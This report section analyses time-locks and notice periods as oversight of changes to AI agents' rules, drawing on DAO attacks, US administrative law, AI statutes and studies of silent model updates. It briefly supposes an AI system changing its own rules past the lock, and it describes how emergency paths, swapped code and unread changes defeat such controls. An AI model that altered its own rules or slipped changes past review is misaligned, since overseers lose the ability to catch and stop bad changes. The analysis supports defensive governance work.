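For a reworded prompt or a model update, a comparison covers only a sample of conversations, so the safe course is to treat either change as loosening the rules. An amendment that tightens some rules and loosens others can often be split. The shop could lower its limit to $300 today and queue the part about the second model, as long as its staff can handle the extra requests in the meantime.

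Making tightening fast and loosening slow can also delay the correction of mistakes. If someone means to lower a limit from $500 to $400 but types $4, the mistake takes effect at once and the correction has to wait 72 hours. Letting any official restore the previous policy immediately would solve this, but it would also let that official undo a fix that a colleague had just made. Requiring a second official to approve the restoration is a reasonable compromise, since the previous policy has already been reviewed.

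### The emergency path

Some urgent changes don't qualify as tightening. A security fix may replace code whose effects nobody can classify as tightening or loosening within an hour. A loosening change can also be urgent. If a storm strands thousands of passengers, an airline may want its agent to book hotels above the usual price limit, and after a 72-hour wait the change would come too late to help them.

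An emergency path solves this by skipping or shortening the delay, but it also weakens the lock. If a person can use several routes to make the same change, with delays *D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the protection against that person is only

min(*D*<sub>1</sub>, *D*<sub>2</sub>, …).

A seven-day lock with a one-hour emergency path gives one hour's protection against anyone who can use that path. At Drift, two stolen approvals let the attackers act without delay.

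Who may use the path should therefore depend on what the path can do. Stopping an agent usually does limited and reversible harm, so one person can safely have that power. AESP gives the agent's owner an emergency freeze that rejects pending requests, blocks new actions and stays in force after a restart. The freeze can't recall payments the system has already signed or spending allowances the owner has already granted. It would also block a safety shut-off, as in the boiler example. Compound had no such switch. If a single official had been able to pause rewards, they could have done so within hours.

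An urgent change that loosens the rules should need approval from more people, including at least one outside the team that wants it. A company can often avoid making such a change. The airline could keep the normal limit and let staff approve expensive rooms one by one. Or it could write a storm policy in the spring, put it through the full delay and leave it switched off until a named official, who could not change its contents, declares a storm.

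An emergency change also needs an end date. Otherwise a temporary exception can become permanent because nobody gets round to removing it. Goujon requires ordinary approval after a fast restriction but sets no deadline for it. A stricter design would let every emergency change lapse after a period *E* unless the ordinary process had confirmed it. If people need a time *T* to prepare the permanent version, the period must satisfy

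*E* ≥ *T* + *D*.

With two days of preparation and a 72-hour delay, *E* has to be at least five days. If it were three, an emergency restriction would lapse two days before the permanent fix could take effect, leaving the system exposed in between. At Compound, where the full repair took nine days, a one-week pause would have ended too early. The people who made the emergency change should not be able to renew it by themselves, because a series of one-week exceptions can last for years.

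Somebody who didn't use the emergency path should review each use soon afterwards, checking both the text of the change and whether the emergency was real. The review discourages people from calling something urgent because they are impatient, though it can't undo the harm. Reviewers should also test an emergency change, even after it is live, because haste produces mistakes. The side effects of Proposal 63, which was written in hours, took days to sort out.

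An emergency exception that is too easy to claim can make the rule ineffective. If a company makes 40 changes a month and 30 of them take the emergency path, its 72-hour lock applies to only ten, and probably not the riskiest ten, because people who expect objections have the most reason to claim an emergency. US law has the same problem with its "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip public notice of a new rule. A company can at least publish the share of changes that skip the delay and treat a rising share as a fault in the process. If the same kind of change is repeatedly urgent, the ordinary delay is probably too long for it.

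### When nobody can agree on the next policy

With an ordinary time-lock, disagreement leaves the old policy in force indefinitely. This can happen on Cardano, the blockchain whose voting rules came up earlier. If its members pass a vote of no confidence in the Constitutional Committee, the whole committee is removed, and no change that needs the committee's approval can pass until members elect a new one. This prevents anyone from using the gap to push through a bad change, but it also blocks good changes.

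Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, propose making the current rules expire instead. The guarantees would be built into AI chips, with a separate processor on each device enforcing rules about what the chip may compute, so that countries could trust one another to follow an agreement. Nobody has deployed such a system internationally, and the proposal is far more ambitious than a lock on one company's agent.

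In their basic scheme, a fixed group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, must all sign each new ruleset. Each ruleset has a lifetime of, for example, three months, which a clock on the device tracks. The first versions might last only one month, so that developers could correct bugs quickly. The device locks if its owner hasn't installed a new ruleset before the old one expires. This prevents a country from ignoring a stricter ruleset and running its chips under the old one forever.

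The proposal uses expiry, which sets the latest moment at which old rules can end. It has no time-lock to set the earliest moment at which new rules can start, so it doesn't make a signed ruleset wait before taking effect.

When a ruleset is due to expire, any state whose approval is needed for the next one could refuse to sign and let the world's AI chips lock unless the others gave in to its demands. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest letting some of the approvers, such as a majority, extend the current ruleset when the full group can't agree on a new one.

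Extensions can be abused too. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter ruleset after learning of a new danger. If one signature is enough for an extension, one state could secretly extend the old ruleset and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed.

Requiring more signatures makes this harder but brings back the original threat. With three approvers and a majority rule, two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Chips could also report which version they run, but a state might claim some were lost in transit and hide them in a secret data centre. A third idea is to number every signature so that an approver can't sign two conflicting versions, though the details still need research.

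An expired device could fall back on a restrictive baseline instead of locking. The baseline would still permit small-scale computing, which would limit how much control future rule-makers could gain over ordinary users. Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. The baseline would make expiry less catastrophic and reduce the need for a separate way to extend rulesets, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early devices.

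They also consider a ratchet, a rule that later rulesets can only become more permissive. Users could then accept a device without worrying that a future update would turn it against them. The simplest version has no forced updates, so people install a new ruleset only if it gives them more freedom. But with a ratchet, nobody can add a restriction when evidence of a new danger appears. A ratchet makes more sense if the first rules are very strict, as they might be if a major accident led governments to ban large computations by default and then allow them type by type.

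This ratchet runs in the opposite direction to the two-speed rule, which makes tightening easy. Aarne and Petrie worry about rule-makers who abuse their power over users, while Goujon and Wang worry about agents that get too much freedom. A company that controls its own agent has more reason to worry about the agent's freedom, but its customers may have more reason to worry about abuse of power if a sudden restriction could lock them out of a service they depend on.

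The company could combine expiry with a time-lock. If each version of its policy lasts 90 days and every renewal has to wait seven days, somebody must queue the renewal by day 83, and preferably earlier in case a canceller stops it. In Guda and colleagues' design, the system sends a case to a person if no approved policy is within its dates, which is a sensible fallback for a missed deadline. A refund agent could then still answer questions while staff handled the payments. The agent in charge of the boilers should still be able to shut them down, even after its policy expires.

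## Notice and delay in law and in developers' practice

Laws and company policies on changing rules impose four duties that people often group together as "notice", but only one of them works like a time-lock. Suppose a shop raises its refund agent's limit at time *x* and publishes the new limit at time *p*.

- Disclosure after the change: the shop must publish within a period *k* of making the change, so *p* ≤ *x* + *k*.
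- Notice before the change: the shop must publish first, so *p* < *x*, but a minute beforehand will do unless the rule sets a minimum.
- Standstill: the change can't take effect until a period *D* after publication, so *x* ≥ *p* + *D*. This is the timing condition of a time-lock, with publication in place of queuing.
- Approval by someone else: an outside body must agree at some moment *a*, and *x* ≥ *a*.

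If the shop has 30 days to disclose, it can pay faulty refunds for a month before anyone outside sees the new limit. Approval guarantees that one outside body has examined the change, but it doesn't necessarily give anyone else time to react. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses a proposal for this kind of approval, under which a company would need a government licence before releasing an AI model, much as an aircraft maker needs certification. The paper warns that administrative procedure may be too slow for this.

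### Thirty days for US rules

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires US federal agencies to give notice of a new rule and to wait before it takes effect. An agency publishes a proposed rule, considers the public's comments and issues a final rule with an explanation. Section 553(d), as printed in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, requires the agency to publish the final rule at least 30 days before its effective date. The wait comes after people have had a chance to argue about the text, as at Compound, where a 48-hour lock followed a public vote.

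A rule that "relieves a restriction" is exempt from the 30 days and can take effect at once, while a new restriction has to wait. This is the opposite of the two-speed rule for AI agents. The exception makes sense for government rules because people who must obey a new restriction need time to prepare. An AI agent doesn't need time to prepare for a lower spending limit, and its rules mostly protect other people. A company that copied the exception would therefore speed up its riskiest changes. The reasoning does apply when a change burdens customers. If a shop's agent is going to require a receipt for every refund, a month's notice would give customers time to start keeping their receipts.

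An agency with "good cause" can also skip the wait. The Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, explains in *Procedures for Noncontroversial and Expedited Rulemaking* (1995) that the Act has two separate good-cause exceptions. One lets an agency skip the proposal and comments if they would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. The other lets it shorten the 30 days. Agencies normally rely on both to issue an interim final rule, which takes effect first and is opened to comments afterwards. But agencies sometimes issue an interim rule without prior comments and still wait before it takes effect. A company could separate its emergency exceptions in the same way, so that permission to skip a check doesn't automatically include permission to skip the delay.

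*Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) cites an example of the good cause exception from the attorney general's manual of 1947. If an accident investigation shows that an air safety rule must change, the aviation regulator can issue the new rule immediately. Courts have held that agencies should use the exception only in emergencies of this kind.

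### How often agencies use the exception

*Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covers major rules from January 2013 to January 2025. Major rules are those with large economic effects. GAO found that agencies had issued 116 of them as interim final rules, without a proposal, and had cited good cause for 82 of those 116, or 71 per cent.

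That percentage makes the exception sound more common than it was, because the sample included only rules issued without a proposal. The 82 rules are 7 per cent of the 1,177 major rules that agencies issued in those 12 years. The pandemic also inflated the count. Agencies issued 128 major rules without a proposal, including 12 of another type, and 55 of the 128 were responses to COVID-19.

These figures concern skipped comment periods. Better evidence on skipped waiting periods comes from another law, the Congressional Review Act, which requires a 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect. GAO's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that agencies claimed good cause to avoid or shorten that wait for 70 of 462 major rules, or 15 per cent, between January 2021 and January 2025. Twenty-eight of the 70 were related to COVID-19.

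Use of the exceptions may have risen since. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which agencies skipped notice and comment for about 31 per cent of final rules from 20 January to 31 July 2025. The count includes rules of every size and every exception, so it isn't comparable with GAO's figure. A presidential memorandum of April 2025 also directed agencies to repeal certain rules without notice and comment where the good cause exception allowed it.

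Hart-Curran and Kranz object mainly that a rule with immediate effect can change the situation before a court can review it. A company or state that wins its case a year later may already have lost the protection it was defending. A standstill gives opponents at least some time to go to court. Customers of an AI company usually have no comparable court to go to, so the same 30 days would help them less.

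Interim rules also tend to stay in place without being finalised. Agencies asked for comments on 115 of the 116 rules in GAO's study and received some on 109. But 64 of the 116 had no later final rule, so GAO couldn't use one to check whether the agency had acted on the comments. Agencies may still issue some of those final rules. In an older count that Hart-Curran and Kranz cite, about 60 per cent of interim rules were never finalised.

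Twelve of the rules were direct final rules, which take effect on a stated date unless somebody submits an adverse comment. If somebody does, the agency must withdraw the rule and can start again with an ordinary proposal. In effect, this is a time-lock during which any member of the public can trigger the change's cancellation. It suits changes that nobody is likely to oppose.

All 12 rules took effect. The agencies received comments but decided that none justified a withdrawal. Eleven of the rules came from the Department of Energy under a law with its own procedure, so they are weak evidence about direct final rules in general. But they show that the author of a change may also judge the objections to it. If a company adopted direct final rules for small amendments, someone other than the proposer should decide whether an objection counts.

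### Sixty days, counted by hand

The Congressional Review Act gives Congress 60 days to consider a major rule before it takes effect. If *p* is the day of publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and *r* the day on which both houses of Congress have received the rule, then

*x* ≥ max(*p*, *r*) + 60.

If an agency publishes a rule on 1 March and the Senate receives its copy on 10 March, the rule can take effect on 9 May at the earliest.

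GAO found that agencies had set effective dates before the 60 days were up for 119 of the 462 major rules, about a quarter, without claiming an exception. Nineteen of these fell short by less than five days, which looks like miscounting. But 43 allowed less than 30 days, and Congress received some rules only after their stated effective dates.

Part of the trouble is determining when the delay starts. The Act doesn't define what it means for Congress to receive a rule, and both houses require paper copies. The Department of Health and Human Services counted some of its rules from the day a preliminary version went on public display, although the Act counts from official publication. The Department of Energy sometimes allows 75 days to be safe, but has no written policy of doing so.

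Some agencies comply much more often than others. The health department set dates that were too early for 53 of its 105 major rules, while the Environmental Protection Agency did so for one of 35 and the Securities and Exchange Commission for one of 29. The two lower rates suggest that agencies can comply even with paper copies.

No step in the process rejects an effective date that is too early. The agency supplies the date, and the government generally updates the official code of regulations on that day. GAO reports to Congress on each major rule, but its report doesn't stop the rule from taking effect. A software time-lock would avoid both problems by blocking the change until the notice period ends. A company that only writes "60 days' notice" into a policy document should expect some changes to take effect early.

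### Statutes and codes on AI

The EU AI Act requires a check before some changes. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment, a documented check against the Act's requirements, before they sell the system. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3(23) defines as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For many high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself, without outside approval. The duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

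A provider can therefore avoid a second assessment by planning its changes in advance. For medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a fuller version of this idea, the predetermined change control plan, under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application.

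Suppose a company sells software that flags suspected strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals as long as the software still finds 95 per cent of strokes in a fixed test set. Extending the software to children would fall outside the plan. The regulator reviews the range of allowed changes and the tests once, like the people who set the office building's temperature limits, and later changes within that range don't have to wait. The approach depends on good tests, because a retrained version that passes a poor test can go straight into hospitals.

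California's SB 53 covers the safety frameworks in which large AI developers explain how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A developer that materially modifies its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A change could therefore be in effect for almost a month before the public learned of it. SB 53 also requires a transparency report by the time a developer deploys a substantially modified frontier model, meaning one of the largest and most capable models. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish material changes to their safety frameworks.

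The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI provides for faster but less public notice. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to give the AI Office, part of the European Commission, access to any update of their safety framework within five business days of confirming the update.

The framework provisions concern the rules a developer sets for itself. They don't require a developer to publish anything when it rewrites a chatbot's system prompt without changing its framework.

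Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, criticise AI governance frameworks for rarely tying key words such as "material" and "substantial" to a measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it mainly fits fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). A new prompt or safety filter can change what users get without any training.

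### When a model update amends a government rule

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) tries to define which model updates should matter in law. His proposal covers the AI systems that US agencies use themselves. In their 2025 inventory, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact.

Consider a system that recommends decisions on disability benefits. After retraining, it approves the same share of claims as before, but it now relies on medical evidence where it used to rely on work history. The written rule hasn't changed, yet claimants have to argue their cases differently. Caputo would treat an update as material if it significantly affected outcomes, reasoning or the people involved. He suggests looking at four things:

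- whether the rate or distribution of outcomes shifts by more than a threshold set in advance;
- whether different factors drive the decisions;
- whether some groups fare worse, even if overall accuracy improves;
- whether the system has a new basic structure, as opposed to new training on the same one.

A decision diff can measure a policy change's effects on outcomes and groups, but it can miss a change in reasoning when the test cases all come out the same, as they might in the disability example. Caputo suggests also comparing the neural network's internal activity on a fixed set of cases. Retraining changes some of that activity almost by definition, so reviewers would need a way to tell which differences matter.

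After a material change, the agency would have to update its public file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo describes this as lighter than full notice and comment. But he also argues that an update that materially alters the standard being applied in effect amends the agency's rule, so the Administrative Procedure Act's amendment process should apply. Such an update would normally have to wait the full 30 days. He doesn't fix the boundary between the two kinds of update, so an agency in a hurry would have a reason to classify its updates as the kind that needs only the lighter process.

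The table sorts these rules by duty.

| Rule | Duty | Time limit | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrative Procedure Act, section 553(b)–(c) | Notice, with public comment | No minimum stated there | Publication of the proposal |
| Administrative Procedure Act, section 553(d) | Standstill | 30 days | Publication of the final rule |
| Congressional Review Act, major rules | Standstill | 60 days | Publication or receipt by Congress, whichever is later |
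| EU AI Act, Article 43(4) | Approval if an outside body assesses the system; otherwise a self-check | Until the assessment is complete | A substantial modification |
| EU code of practice, Measure 1.4 | Disclosure to the AI Office | Five business days | Confirmation of the update |
| SB 53, changes to the framework | Disclosure | 30 days | A material modification |
| SB 53, modified frontier models | Notice, or disclosure at the same moment | By deployment | No waiting period to start |
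| RAISE Act, changes to the framework | Disclosure | After the change | A material modification |
| FDA change control plans | Approval in advance | No wait for changes within the plan | No waiting period to start |
| Caputo's proposal | Notice | None set | A material model change |

Both fixed waits apply to government rules in general. No entry written specifically for AI sets a minimum time between publishing a change and putting it into force.

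### Developers' promises about their own rules

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a revised safety framework in 2025, but none of these revisions required a waiting period.

Anthropic's policy came closest to requiring a delay. The May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required board approval for changes, and the company promised to update the public version before any change took effect. The promise set no minimum notice period, so Anthropic could have kept it by publishing a change one minute before putting it into effect. A company can also amend such a promise, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

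OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 let the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge any such adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. It did not require a delay between the acknowledgement and the adjustment. A delay would matter most here, because competitive pressure could plausibly lead to a hasty decision.

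Developers usually publish their rules on how models behave. OpenAI issues dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, so readers can compare the texts after a change. xAI also decided to publish Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edit.

### Notice that a model will disappear

Developers give advance notice when they retire a model. On 29 October 2026, Facchini read the public documents and terms of five model providers and of Together AI, which hosts other developers' models (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). He classified 43 passages with a language model's help and compared the stated notice periods with what happened to the models in his study.

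| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice for a model in the study |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants | GPT-4.1: 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | Mistral Large 2411: 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: only the removal date is known |
| Google | None for stable models | Gemini 2.0 Flash: about 3.5 months |

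Only OpenAI and Mistral had both a stated notice period and a retirement to compare with it, and each gave half the notice it had stated. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. Two cases are too few to estimate how often providers give less notice than they state, and one person did all the classifying.

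The providers state these periods in online documentation, which they can edit. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model or notice of changes to it. Anthropic's 60-day period, for example, is in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Customers therefore have little to rely on if a provider shortens the period.

If a provider keeps its promise to give notice before retiring a model, customers have time to move to another one, and the notice period works as a standstill on switching the old model off. The promise doesn't cover changes to the model's rules. Anthropic redeployed its model Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and unchanged weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI says that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of the same model. Neither change retires a model, so a retirement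 policy doesn't cover it.

A redirect is harder to classify. Google says in its changelog of 8 October 2026 that requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The old name still works, so a rule bundle that records only the name would not show the switch. The company could learn of it from Google's website but not from the model's reply.

Facchini's main experiment suggests how much such changes can matter. He asked models from the five providers whether to invest in start-ups and how much, varying the founder's name and university but keeping the pitch the same. He ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, using 248,400 requests in total. Every model favoured founders from elite universities, but by very different amounts.

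GPT-4.1 was the only original model still available under the same name a year later, and it still showed this preference, at about four-fifths of its earlier size. The documents don't show whether OpenAI had changed anything in between. The change was larger between DeepSeek's original model, which gave founders from elite universities about €31,000 more on average, and its successor, which gave them about €75,000 more. Of the changes in this preference between old and new models, DeepSeek's had the strongest statistical support. The gap for Google's models fell from about €32,000 to €21,000, but that result was not statistically significant after the strictest correction for the number of comparisons.

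For a fund that used DeepSeek's model for such decisions, the switch to the successor would have amounted to a large policy amendment that the fund never wrote. Six months' notice of the retirement would have given the fund time to test the successor, but testing could have caught the change only if the fund knew to look for it.

### Silent updates

Abraham and Bucknall studied disclosure more broadly in August 2026. They call an update silent if it materially affects what users experience and the provider doesn't publicly link the change to a named version and a date. A new system prompt or safety filter can count, even if the model stays the same.

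One author scored nine providers on 29 questions, such as whether the provider keeps a changelog and whether its safety tests name the exact version tested. The maximum score was 37 points. The scoring was based on public documents and ordinary access to the models, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

| Provider | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 |
| Cohere | 22 |
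| Anthropic | 20 |
| Google | 18 |
| xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek | 15 each |
| AI21 | 12 |
| Meta | 8 |

The average was 16.4. Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere, for instance, and it came slightly ahead of OpenAI as a share of available points. Meta's access was partly behind a waiting list, which made some questions hard to answer. The scores also measure what outsiders can see, so a provider with careful internal reviews and poor public records would score badly.

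Eight of the nine providers keep a changelog, but use it mainly for launches and prices. Only three or four document changes in the behaviour of an existing version (the paper gives both numbers), and two mark the changes that affect safety. None of the seven providers with a chatbot discloses which dated version of the model the chatbot uses.

No provider ties its content policy to a version of the model. Each policy covers the whole service, so an outsider can't tell which policy text applied to a particular model when the provider tested it. No provider offered a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one in the safety report, though Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed version there.

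Outsiders can look for unannounced changes by sending the same questions every week and comparing the answers. But the terms of six of the nine providers forbid benchmarking or restrict competing uses in ways that could cover it, so an auditor who runs these tests might be breaking the contract.

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers to replace the vague word "material". A large shift in capability, or in how often the model refuses requests, would require a full new evaluation. A measurable drift in answers to a fixed set of prompts would require updated documentation. A change to a component such as the system prompt, a filter or the available tools would require a logged disclosure within a fixed period. Their thresholds are only illustrations. A provider could also keep a model's answers to the test prompts stable while its other answers changed.

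The trigger for components is the one that would cover an edited prompt, but it requires only disclosure. A provider could comply while its system was already using the new prompt to answer millions of people. To turn this duty into a standstill, the provider would have to log the change and then wait before deploying it.

Replicate, one of seven hosting companies in the study, already identifies each deployed model by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. Anyone who notes the hash during a test can later check whether the same version is still running. If a host also published the next version's hash a week before switching, and let customers try that version in the meantime, customers could run their own decision diff before the change reached their users.

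## Whether a delay gives meaningful oversight

Oversight is meaningful when a person or body understands a change, has the time and independence to judge it, and can stop it. A time-lock provides only the time. For example, a customer who runs a decision diff during a week's notice may find a serious fault and still have no way to stop the change.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a similar standard for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to the risk of relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the Article is vague about how much overseers must understand.

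Article 14 also concerns oversight of the running system rather than the changes to its rules that a time-lock delays. A recruiter who understands a tool that ranks job applicants, and can overrule it, satisfies much of the Article even if she never hears that the company is about to change the ranking rules. The Article does not give overseers a minimum time to think, and it generally does not require them to be independent of the people whose work they check.

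The case for time-locks as a form of oversight rests on five premises:

1. Every relevant change passes through the lock.
2. People can understand the queued change.
3. Someone competent examines it.
4. That person can cancel a bad change, and will.
5. The harm comes only after the change executes.

The first and last are hardest to guarantee when an AI system changes its own rules, which the next section covers. The other three depend mostly on people, and a failure in any of them is enough to let a bad change through.

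Suppose reviewers can understand 90 per cent of bad changes, examine 60 per cent of those, and cancel 80 per cent of the ones they examine. The lock then stops 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43 per cent, of bad changes. The figures are invented, but they show how three fairly good steps can produce a poor result. A longer delay improves the result only if reviewers are failing at one of these steps for lack of time.

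### Whether people can understand the change

A DAO proposal contains a description in ordinary language and the code that will run if members approve it. Most members can't read the code, so they vote on the description, and usually nothing ensures that the code matches it.

*Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,190 executed proposals from 358 DAOs on Ethereum. The researchers' software flagged 671 whose descriptions did not appear to match what the code did. They checked these by hand and confirmed 544, while the other 127 were ambiguous. Of the confirmed cases, 69 showed clear malicious intent. The other 475 were irresponsible, meaning the description left out something important but no obvious attack followed.

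DAOs had already executed all of these proposals, so whatever review the DAOs had did not stop them. Some had probably waited in a time-lock. But the researchers don't compare DAOs with and without a time-lock, so their figures can't show how much a delay helped. The software could reconstruct the effects of only 9,098 of the proposals, so it may have missed some mismatches in the rest.

Nobody used the 475 irresponsible proposals to steal anything, but they still make malicious proposals harder to notice. Some administrators treated the public proposal as a private change log and wrote almost nothing, and members who see many vague descriptions get used to approving them. A company has the same problem if its engineers label every prompt change "minor fixes".

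To find mismatches, the software runs each proposal through the vote, the wait and the execution on a copy of the blockchain. A language model then looks for a passage in the description that explains each action the code took. In a test on 144 proposals, GPT-4o found 47 per cent of the mismatches when asked whether the code did anything harmful or hidden that the description hadn't mentioned, and 83 per cent when asked to find the supporting passage for each action. A human reviewer could likewise match each line of a decision diff to the proposer's description.

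An earlier study, *Demystifying the DAO Governance Process* (Ma, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), reports that about 90 per cent of 25,051 proposals lacked a description consistent with their code, while Cai and colleagues confirmed a mismatch in about 5 per cent of theirs. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. Ma and colleagues counted a proposal as inconsistent if its description omitted one function or one parameter, such as an amount. They also counted 16,497 proposals with no description of the code at all, of which 14,601 came from a single platform, Aragon. Their abstract gives the overall share as "over 60%", so the exact figure deserves little weight. The study is better evidence that DAOs explain their code badly than that attackers often exploit this.

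Understanding a proposal also doesn't help if the code that runs is different from the code that was reviewed. In May 2023, the DAO behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from, approved a proposal that looked harmless. Ma and colleagues report that the attacker changed the proposal's code after the vote and before the proposal executed, and they put the loss at $2 million. With another week to review the proposal, members still could not have seen the replacement code, but they might have noticed that the code could be replaced.

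The content condition described earlier is meant to prevent this kind of substitution, but it works only if the hash covers the program itself and not only the address where it is stored. The attack seems to be rare. Ma and colleagues checked the programs that proposals in their data would call and found none open to the same substitution. About 1 per cent of those programs had no published source code, so members could not practically read them.

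A reviewer who has the right text of a change to an AI agent may still not know what the agent will do. Running a DAO's code on a copy of the blockchain gives an exact list of the code's actions, at least under the conditions at that moment, but there is no way to get such a list for a reworded prompt or a new model. Bodkin and colleagues want AI developers to prove that they understand their own research, but don't expect anyone to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour. When a prompt or model changes, a reviewer can at best understand what the tests covered and what they left out.

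### False alarms

Cai and colleagues also tested their detector on a separate set of 3,864 proposals that two experts had labelled. Of the proposals the detector flagged, 81.7 per cent were mismatched (its precision), and it flagged 98.3 per cent of all the mismatched proposals (its recall).

The detector found about 878 of the set's 893 mismatched proposals and missed about 15. It also flagged about 197 of the 2,971 sound proposals, a false-alarm rate of 6.6 per cent.

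Precision depends on how common bad proposals are. If π is the share of proposals that are mismatched, *R* the recall and *F* the false-alarm rate, then

precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

In the labelled set, 23 per cent of proposals were mismatched. The table shows what happens when mismatches are rarer, assuming recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

| Share mismatched | Mismatched, out of 10,000 | Found | False alarms | Precision |
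|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2,311 | 2,272 | 509 | 82% |
| 5% | 500 | 492 | 629 | 44% |
| 1% | 100 | 98 | 655 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 10 | 661 | 1.5% |

In the last row, reviewers investigate about 67 false alarms for each real mismatch. The detector is as good as in the first row, but there are far more sound proposals that it could flag by mistake.

The false-alarm rate can also vary between sets of proposals. In the scan of 10,190 proposals, the rate was about 1.5 per cent, even counting all 127 ambiguous cases as false alarms. But only 69 of the 671 flags, about one in ten, led to a malicious proposal.

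The detector looks for mismatches between a change and its description, so a harmful change that is described accurately would pass. Cai and colleagues present it as a way to choose which proposals people should examine. They accept false alarms because each takes only some of a reviewer's time, while one missed proposal can empty a treasury. That is reasonable if reviewers still take the alarms seriously after dozens of false ones.

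### Whether anyone examines it

Some changes go through because nobody examines them. At a DAO called Aggregated Finance, a proposal passed the vote and moved 90 ether, Ethereum's currency, even though its entire description was the letter "a". Anyone who read the description could have seen, without a language model, that it explained nothing.

In October 2023, an attacker submitted a proposal to take over the assets of another DAO, Synthetify. Voting was open for seven days, but Ma and colleagues report that no members took an active part, and the DAO lost $230,000. The delay made no difference because nobody used it. Ma and colleagues blame the lack of instructions on how to take part, though that may be only part of the reason. Such instructions are rare, since only 183 of the 16,427 DAOs in their study had a working website with documentation.

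A company that pays reviewers can avoid having its changes go entirely unread, but it may still make more changes than they can read. Suppose it makes 40 changes a day to its agents' rules and its reviewers can read 24. In the long run, they read 60 per cent, and 16 changes a day take effect unread. Lengthening the delay from two days to seven raises the number of changes waiting at any time from 80 to 280, but doesn't increase the share that reviewers read.

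A longer delay helps reviewers handle a temporary rush of changes. If 100 changes arrive on a Monday and none for the rest of the week, reviewers who read 24 a day need just over four days to read them all. They would have time for only 48 during a two-day delay, but could finish within a seven-day one.

Requiring a reviewer to record a pass before a change takes effect would keep unread changes from running. But if the company kept making 40 changes a day, the backlog would grow by 16 a day and reach 480 after a month. Managers would then have a strong reason to ask reviewers to record passes faster.

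The company can make fewer changes, hire more reviewers or choose which changes people read. If one change in 100 were bad, a detector with the recall and false-alarm rate from the labelled test would flag about three of each day's 40 changes. The reviewers could examine those three carefully and spend the rest of their time on a random sample of the others to find out what the detector misses.

### AI-written code and its reviewers

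Software companies are already short of reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a company whose chief technology officer decided in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they go in. By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 per cent of new pull requests, according to the company's labels.

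The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer wrote about as many reviews with comments as before, roughly three a month, but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment. This suggests that most of the extra work went into the quickest kind of approval, though a reviewer may read a change carefully and still approve it without comment.

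The company didn't see a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that engineers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes were no more likely than others to be reversals of earlier changes. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught little, or automated review made up for them, or the faults haven't appeared yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually enthusiastic.

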